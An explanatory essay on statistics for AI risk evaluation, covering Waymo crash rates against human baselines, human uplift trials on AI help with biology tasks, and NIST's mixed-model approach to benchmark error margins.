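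In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, a paper by Waymo employees, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) used public data from 2022, starting with police records, to estimate how often human drivers crash. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The second rate is the right comparison because a driverless fleet's record resembles a single driver's. Scanlon and colleagues list five earlier publications that used the first rate, which makes human drivers look much safer. In 2022, the average police-reported crash in the US involved 1.78 vehicles.

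The steps produced these rates, in crashed vehicles per million miles:

| Human drivers, 2022 | US | Phoenix area | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reported crashes | 3.29 | 3.91 | 4.24 | 2.63 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 3.43 | 3.93 | 4.39 | 2.81 |
| Surface streets only, without freeways | 4.10 | 4.31 | 5.86 | 3.39 |
| Only crashes with a reported injury | 1.21 | 1.24 | 3.98 | 1.54 |
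| Corrected for injury crashes not reported to police | 1.76 | 1.81 | 5.82 | 2.26 |

In the last step, Scanlon and colleagues divided the non-fatal part of the rate by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo then adjusts the rate by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. San Francisco's human rate on the Safety Impact page is 6.71, compared with 5.82 in the table.

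### How much the choices matter

Removing freeways, correcting for unreported crashes and reweighting by neighbourhood all raise the human rate and make Waymo look better. Each has a sound reason, but it is worth checking what happens without them. The following reductions all use Waymo's 183 injury crashes, except where San Francisco is left out:

| Baseline | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
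|---|---|---|
| Waymo's published baseline | 3.77 | 82% |
| The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.57 | 74% |
| Waymo's published baseline, leaving out San Francisco | 2.49 | 73% |
| US surface streets, with the correction | 1.76 | 62% |
| US surface streets, without the correction | 1.21 | 44% |

The correction for unreported crashes is the least certain step, because it is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between cities. Even if people reported every injury crash to the police, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The national baselines are poor comparisons for a taxi service in dense cities, so 44% is closer to a worst case than to a reasonable estimate. Someone who also confused crashes with crashed vehicles would divide 1.21 by about 1.78, get 0.68 and conclude that Waymo is no safer than people.

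San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected if humans had driven all of those miles, so the overall reduction depends heavily on that city. Waymo reports a 90% reduction there, compared with 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles.

The result also depends on the outcome. Waymo publishes percentages and differences that imply these counts:

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
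|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The 95% reduction is less precise than the 82% because it is based on only three serious crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. But the human figure for serious injuries is probably too low, because it isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Scanlon and colleagues cite a San Francisco study in which 39% of vehicle occupants with severe injuries had no police report.

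Reductions are smaller for milder outcomes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

For crashes with any damage, the human baseline is too uncertain to be much use. Scanlon and colleagues tried two published estimates of how many damage-only crashes go unreported, 60% and 84%, which give national rates of 8.94 and 19.8 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with a rate of 8 would look 11% better than human drivers on the first estimate and 60% better on the second. Scanlon and colleagues recommend using more severe outcomes where possible.

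### Why deaths took so long to measure

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and also the rarest. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US has had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so a new fleet could easily drive tens of millions of miles without a death even if it were no safer than human drivers.

The rule of three gives the distance at which a record without deaths starts to mean something. Suppose each mile carries a small probability p of a death. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible, set that probability to 5%:

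(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If p were higher than this, the chance of seeing no deaths would have been less than 5%. So if n trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. The rule works for any rare event, such as a chatbot's failures on a set of prompts.

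RAND, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. It used the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives:

n = 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million miles assume that nobody dies. After one death, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n, and the fleet needs 435 million miles to rule out the human rate. The rule also says nothing about how likely a safer fleet is to have a clean record in the first place. For that, Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from the US baseline. The distances are in millions of miles:

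| Fleet's true rate, as a share of the human rate | Any reported injury | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 56 | 340 |
| 25% | 5.7 | 93 | 560 |
| 50% | 15 | 240 | 1,451 |
| 75% | 66 | 1,065 | 6,429 |

A fleet that halved the rate of fatal crashes would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles to show it reliably, but only 15 million to show that it had halved the rate of injury crashes.

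### What is known about fatal crashes now

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles through June, just short of RAND's figure of 275 million. Waymo (2026) had reported about 220 million through March, so at that pace it would have passed RAND's figure in July. It still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Its other figures do allow a rough check. The three crashes in the category "serious injury or worse" include any deaths, so at most three were fatal. Scanlon and colleagues give the human rate of involvement in fatal crashes on surface streets as 24.2 per billion miles in the Phoenix area, 39.5 in San Francisco and 23.5 in Los Angeles. Multiplying these by Waymo's miles in each city, and using the national rate of 18.0 for Austin and Atlanta, gives:

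2.2 + 3.3 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 7.6

Human drivers would therefore have been in about seven or eight fatal crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had the same true rate, they would be in three or fewer fatal crashes about 5.5% of the time and two or fewer about 2% of the time.

This is encouraging but not conclusive. San Francisco's rate comes from only 34 vehicles in one year. If the national rate is used for every city, the expected number of fatal crashes falls to 4.9, and three would be unremarkable. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious category until it has the police report, so the count of three could rise. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) has since provided baselines for fatal crashes in the 50 largest US urban areas, which should make a later comparison more reliable.

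Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest how the cars might prevent deaths, but they depend on Waymo's own reconstructions and can't reveal new kinds of failure on the road.

### Company data and independent studies

Much of this evidence comes from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Waymo says that its crash reports are public, that NHTSA can investigate missing ones, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. This is a good defense of the crash count, since an injured person or an insurer could expose a crash that Waymo hid. The mileage, which Waymo supplies, is harder for outsiders to check. If Waymo had driven only half as far as it says, its injury rate would be 64% lower than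 the human rate instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, did its own comparison. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study is fairly independent, though its lead author, Eric Teoh, had worked with Waymo's researchers on *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a list of recommended methods.

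The institute's results by city look quite different from Waymo's. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's reductions as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Of those three cities, San Francisco is where Waymo reports its largest reduction.

The two studies count different outcomes, and gaps in California's records may explain part of the contrast. The state requires police to submit reports on injury crashes but not on crashes with only property damage. In the 2022 data, 68% of the crashed vehicles reported in San Francisco were in injury crashes, compared with 29% nationally, which suggests that many minor crashes are missing. If the institute used the same records, its rate for human drivers in San Francisco is too low. But the city's streets do seem unusually dangerous, since its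 rates of serious and fatal crashes were also two to three times the national rates.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data from the companies. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at intersections, for example, those crashes should make up a smaller share of their total. The paper's results point the same way as Waymo's, but a comparison of shares can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

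### Average drivers and older cars

The human baseline includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. To find out whether a Waymo is safer than driving home, a sober, attentive driver needs a stricter baseline. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right baseline for measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Both points are reasonable, but they leave open whether a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

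If impaired and distracted driving accounted for 10% of miles and half of the vehicles in injury crashes, the rate for everyone else would be 3.77 × 0.5/0.9 = 2.09 per million miles. Waymo's rate would be 68% lower than that. For the reduction to disappear, that 10% of miles would have to account for about 84% of the vehicles in injury crashes.

Professional drivers are another possible baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, had a significantly higher one. The study used early data, but it shows that a comparison with human drivers doesn't always favour driverless cars.

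Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and modern safety features such as automatic braking prevent some crashes whoever is driving. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to test whether this explained Waymo's advantage, using liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. These figures imply that people in recent models had roughly 20% fewer injury claims than the average driver, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage. Claims also reflect who was liable, which the crash counts ignore. But because Waymo took part in the study, the results don't settle doubts about company data.

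Waymo's cars often drive empty between passengers, so there are fewer people inside to injure, but this is unlikely to explain the result. Their airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82%.

Fault matters too, since Waymo's 183 injury crashes include those that other drivers caused. Understanding AI, a newsletter, examined 45 of the company's most serious crashes and found few that were clearly Waymo's fault. Arguably the clearest case was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. The types of crash fit this account fairly well, since even a very careful car can't always avoid being hit from behind. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

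Finally, Waymo combines results from many versions of its software, so a dangerous update could take a while to show up in the total. The company says that dividing the data by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. That is true for deaths but less convincing for injuries. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and Scanlon and colleagues estimate that a fleet with a quarter of the human injury rate needs only 5.7 million miles to show a difference.

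### What the crash rate missed

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a part of US Route 101 in California that was closed for construction (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Others had driven into work zones before, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in all five areas where it had offered the service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the second such halt of the year.

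The 82% figure could not have revealed this problem, because the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo said it had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, has since provided human baselines for freeways, but adding freeway crashes would not have exposed it either. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents, according to a November 2026 article in Fortune, so driving into a closed lane would have added miles but no crashes, and slightly improved the company's crash rate.

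A more useful metric would be the share of closures that a car enters when it should go around them. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, according to the rule of three. It could stage many of these encounters on a test track, although drivers, cones and police are less predictable on a real freeway.

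A human baseline would be much harder to build. Police records list people who crash in work zones, but a driver who enters a closed lane by mistake and backs out usually leaves no record. Regulators can decide that the behaviour is unacceptable without knowing how often people do it, as California did.

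## Trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

Evaluators can compare driverless cars with human drivers because police record how often people crash. Nobody has comparable records of how often people succeed in misusing biology without AI, so evaluators have to create their own baseline. They give one group of people a model, withhold it from another and compare the results. Uplift is the improvement from having the model.

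### From quiz scores to misuse

Since nobody can experiment with real attacks, evaluators use a series of proxies:

| Evidence | What evaluators observe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Whether a model picks the right answer from a list | Whether it would give that answer without the list |
| Troubleshooting questions | Whether a model can explain what went wrong in an experiment that an expert describes | Whether a novice could describe the problem or follow the advice |
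| Written plans | Whether people write better plans with the model | Manual skill, materials and persistence |
| Laboratory work | Whether people complete harmless tasks | Obtaining materials, and combining the tasks into a whole project |
| Real misuse | Too few cases to measure | |

Batalis illustrates the first gap by noting that many people who can't name the capital of Laos can pick Vientiane from a list that also has London, Paris and Rome. Similarly, she says a model may find errors that testers have inserted into published lab instructions but be unable to help someone whose own experiment has failed.

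Benchmarks are less useful for assessing this risk than they used to be. If a model knows less than experts, it probably can't turn a novice into one, so a low score helps to rule the risk out. But models now exceed the expert baselines on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the researchers on the laboratory trial described below, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. A high score removes one reason to think a model is safe, but a novice could still fail at the later steps.

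Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Such examples can show that a model gives relevant help, but measuring how many more people would succeed with that help than without it requires a control group.

### Two ways to report uplift

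Let p₁ be the success rate of people with the model and p₀ the success rate of the control group. Uplift can be a difference or a ratio:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁/p₀

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people attempt a task, and 20 people succeed with the model and 10 without it. The success rates are 2% and 1%, so a headline could correctly report either that AI doubles the chance of success or that it adds one percentage point. If the rates were 80% and 40%, the ratio would still be 2, but the model would have helped an extra 400 people succeed, rather than an extra 10.

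The difference in success rates is more useful than the ratio for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. But a trial fixes how many people try, so it doesn't measure whether a model encourages more people to do so. If 100 people a year would attempt something with a 1% chance of success, one would succeed on average. If a model raised the chance to 2% and also encouraged another 50 people to try, three would succeed on average. Successes would triple, although the ratio in the trial would be 2.

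Some researchers report a third figure, the odds ratio. If p is the probability of success, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. For success rates of 2% and 1%, the odds ratio is 2.02, almost the same as the ordinary ratio of 2. For 80% and 40%, the ordinary ratio is still 2, but the odds ratio is 6. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that novices with AI models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI models, which is about three and a half times as high, or about 12 percentage points higher.

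Trials also need more people when success rates are low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 1% and 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group. The largest laboratory trial so far had about 77 in each group.

### Choosing the comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology tasks and collected several baselines, so their results show how much the choice matters. On one test of knowledge about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%:

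| Baseline | Baseline score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet search | 10.4% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Experts without AI | 31.0% | 10.3 points | 1.3 |
| Models alone, on average | 41.1% | 0.2 points | 1.0 |

Internet search is the usual baseline, because it is what a novice would otherwise use. The comparison with experts tests whether novices can now do what once took years of training. It probably makes the novices look better than they are, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the study was designed to give novices ample time. The last row suggests that the novices added almost nothing to what the models could do by themselves. On other tests the novices did worse than the models alone, often because they didn't use the models well.

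Comparing novices who use the model with people who have no tools would credit the model for facts that anyone can look up. If the people without tools scored 2%, the ratio of the two groups' scores would be about 21. An earlier model is a better baseline for a company assessing what a new release changes, but this comparison misses any risk that the earlier model already created.

The measured uplift also depends on what the control group receives. In one task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the most relevant scientific paper. The control group scored 58% and the group with models 53%, so the uplift disappeared. The researchers suspect that much of a model's value comes from finding the right source, but this result is only a hint because they accidentally left out part of the task's instructions. The study was also small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 others doing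 the programming tasks.

### Anthropic's trial of written plans

*Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven leading AI developers, Anthropic. Anthropic had reported the trial in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model.

Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet. The others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, which avoids mistaking a model's refusals for a lack of ability. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. Anthropic reported these results:

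| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4.

Anthropic's analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift ratio of 2.8, and significant additional risk at 5 or more. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, but with so few participants the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. If ±13% is the standard deviation among participants and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.8 and 3.6. If ±13% is instead a 95% margin of error on the average, the range is about 1.4 to 4.4. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the risk.

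The upper limit was impossible to reach because the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high. A company that sets a limit as a ratio needs to check that the control group's score is low enough for the limit to be reachable.

The scores are also averages of partial credit, so a plan could earn 63% of the marks and still fail because of a fatal error. Anthropic acknowledges that trials of written plans are much weaker proxies than real-world scenarios, but says it kept a similar limit to be conservative.

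### A randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

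Participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus in a laboratory. They worked alone, without instructions from staff. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

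The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%), so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the control group's 6.6% is taken as exact, the true rate with AI could be from 1.6% to 17%.

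Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, far higher than the rates they observed. At those lower rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.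 It is still the trial's best evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase on a typical task.

Participants' reports were also consistent with a small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

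### Why the null result doesn't settle the question

A trial can miss uplift if its tasks are too hard or too easy. Very few people in either group completed the core tasks, so there was little room for a difference to show. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people that had the opposite problem. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone, including the people without AI, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks.

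The models also change faster than researchers can test them. According to METR, developers released four new frontier models during the eight-week laboratory trial. In 2023, researchers found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with AI and those they wrote with the internet alone, but Anthropic's trial, which used a similar design less than two years later, found a large one. Better models are the most likely explanation, although the two trials were not identical.

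*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined one of the core tasks using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting through a planning step that needed only a computer. The new analysis found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work. When people lacked a workable plan, it was often because a model had given bad advice. Twelve of the 77 finished the task. That is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so a lack of manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

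The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, which would inflate the 41%. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from these models, though only a new trial can show how much.

Even a perfect repeat of the trial would cover only novices, and it would not test whether they could set up a laboratory, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials. METR notes that AI helping teams of experts to design something new is a separate risk and much harder to study, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no established procedure to grade them against.

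The final step, inferring real harm from laboratory success, depends on judgment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

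The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the results, they lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they raised it to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk of an outbreak, compared with their original estimate. These are opinions, and most of the forecasters had just been wrong about the trial. But their estimates make explicit an assumption about how much laboratory uplift raises risk, which people also make, often without stating it, when they treat a fivefold uplift as a fivefold risk.

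### Acting when a risk can't be ruled out

Anthropic had to decide how to release Opus 4 in May 2025, before the laboratory trial began. The third level of safeguards in its policy is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties. Most of Anthropic's tests were "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is safely below a threshold. "Rule-in" tests, which show that a model has crossed a threshold, are harder to run because they usually need human trials.

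Opus 4 fell between the two. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards but said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". The safeguards included filters that block extended help with such weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

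It can be reasonable to adopt safeguards even if a trial hasn't shown that a model is dangerous. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million a year and would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%, so they are easily justified if the trial leaves that chance at 20%.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody has measured the $1 billion. A large enough guess would justify any precaution, including very harmful ones. Filters also block legitimate biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocks on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce such false alarms. It continued to block some research with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology. The size of the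 cut suggests that the original filters significantly hindered researchers. To judge whether the change was wise, outsiders would also need to know how many dangerous requests the looser filters miss.

METR gives practical reasons for adopting filters before a trial shows danger. Good filters take months to build, so a company that waits for that result will not have them ready. Using them sooner also gives the company time to reduce false alarms. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. This schedule works only if the developer can tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

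Anthropic has since gone from being unsure to saying, in September 2026, that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put it in the same category, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. The precaution of 2025 therefore looks sensible in hindsight, although judgments about much newer models don't show that Opus 4 was dangerous.

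### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

Uplift trials measure marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what people could do anyway. There is a strong case for this approach, because models can recite many alarming facts that are also in textbooks, and blocking those facts inconveniences students without stopping anyone determined. Anthropic therefore aimed its 2025 safeguards at help beyond what was possible without language models, not at single facts that are easy to find.

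The baseline for these trials is what people could do anyway, which increasingly includes using AI. Both Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had to keep AI summaries out of their control groups' search results, so an internet without AI was already somewhat artificial in 2025. If evaluators let the control group use ordinary search, with its AI summaries, a new model's measured uplift will shrink even if the model is just as capable.

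Comparing each model with the one before it has a similar effect. Suppose novices have a 1% chance of completing some task, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.5. Every release would be well under a 2.8-fold limit, but after four releases the chance would be about 5%. Because Anthropic worried about this kind of gradual change in another of its biology tests, it did not treat a score similar to an earlier model's as strong evidence of safety. For its main threshold in 2025, it measured success against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023.

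The drawback of a fixed baseline is that it now mostly measures how much AI as a whole has changed since 2023, which a company can't undo by withholding one model. But with the moving baseline, every company has an excuse. If two companies offer equally capable models that each raise the chance of success from 1% to 5%, either can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing while the other is available, even though withdrawing both would bring the chance back to 1%.

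Evaluators could report both figures by adding a third group to their trials, so that one group has no AI, one has the models already widely available, and one has the new model. Comparing the first and last groups would show how much protection society needs, and comparing the last two would show what a particular release changes. METR says adding a model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place, because most of the costs are fixed. But a third group would need its own participants, and the 2025 trial had too few even for two groups.

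## How far benchmark results depend on the evaluator's choices

The biology trial left a wide range of plausible results because only 153 people took part. An evaluator running a benchmark can collect thousands of answers in an afternoon, so the error margin is usually much narrower. But the margin covers only the kinds of error its formula includes. The evaluator's choices, such as which model grades the answers, can move a score by more than the margin.

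### These questions or questions like them

In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions.

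Suppose a model answers 80% of 198 questions correctly. (GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that Keller and colleagues used, has 198.) If the questions are a random sample from a larger population, another sample might have been easier or harder. The usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.056

The model's generalized accuracy could therefore plausibly be between about 74% and 86%. If the evaluator cares only about those 198 questions, this source of error disappears, because the questions are no longer a sample from a larger population.

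Some error remains even then, because a model may answer the same question differently next time. Suppose this one always gets 70% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20%. The variance of a single answer, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, then splits into 0.11 for differences between questions and 0.05 for inconsistency on the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the second part:

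| Runs per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.0 points | 4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.6 points |

An evaluator who wants to measure accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but uses the standard formula will report a margin of error of 5.6 points when the correct margin is 3.1. Using the narrower margin for a claim about new questions is more dangerous, because it makes the claim look more certain than it is.

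The distinction also affects comparisons between models. Suppose a second model scores 76% over ten runs, with the same margins as the first. If the two models' results on individual questions are unrelated, the margin on the difference between their scores is 1.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 6.7 for generalized accuracy. The first model is clearly better on this benchmark but may not be better at such questions in general. In practice, the same questions tend to be hard for both models, which narrows the second margin. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

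*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the narrower target for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the broader one when the problems stand in for a population of tasks. Safety claims usually need the broader target, since a hospital's patients won't ask the exact questions in a test. But even the wider margin is valid only if new questions resemble a random draw from the same population. When researchers rewrote AIR-Bench's prompts, Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and no margin calculated from the original prompts would have shown that this could happen.

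### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. A simple version, for several AI models that answer the same questions more than once, is:

ln(pₘᵢ/(1 − pₘᵢ)) = β + aₘ + dᵢ + wₘᵢ

- pₘᵢ is the probability that model m answers question i correctly. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1 whatever the terms on the right add up to.
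- β is the average log-odds for all models and questions.
- aₘ is how much more or less able model m is than the average model.
- dᵢ is how easy question i is. The equation treats it as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero.
- wₘᵢ is model m's particular strength or weakness on question i, also a random draw. It might be positive for a chemistry question if the developer trained the model on chemistry.

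The statistical model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, such as each AI model's ability, with random ones, such as each question's difficulty. It is closely related to item response theory, which exam designers use.

If β + aₘ is 1.39 for some model and we ignore wₘᵢ, the model has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. That chance falls to 35% if dᵢ is −2 and rises to 97% if dᵢ is 2. Hard questions lower the model's chance more than easy ones raise it. If the values of dᵢ have a standard deviation of 2, the model's average chance over the whole population of questions, called its generalized accuracy, is only about 70%.

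On NIST's real data, the mixed model barely changed the scores, but it did change their margins of error. For generalized accuracy, a plain average of one answer per question gave the widest margins, an average of repeated answers gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. An evaluator using the mixed model could therefore tell two similar AI models apart with fewer questions.

The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. If half of a benchmark's questions are trivial and the other half nearly impossible, a bell curve describes their difficulty poorly, and the narrow margin of error may be wrong. NIST says evaluators can partly check such assumptions against the data.

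The model also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI. The writers may have misjudged the questions, or different things may be hard for people and for language models. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't rely on such labels to balance a test.

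### Consistent and inconsistent failures

The mixed model can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the table problems, their accuracy varied more from question to question. On the arguments, they more often got the same question right once and wrong the next time, possibly because a model that can't tell whether an argument is valid can still guess.

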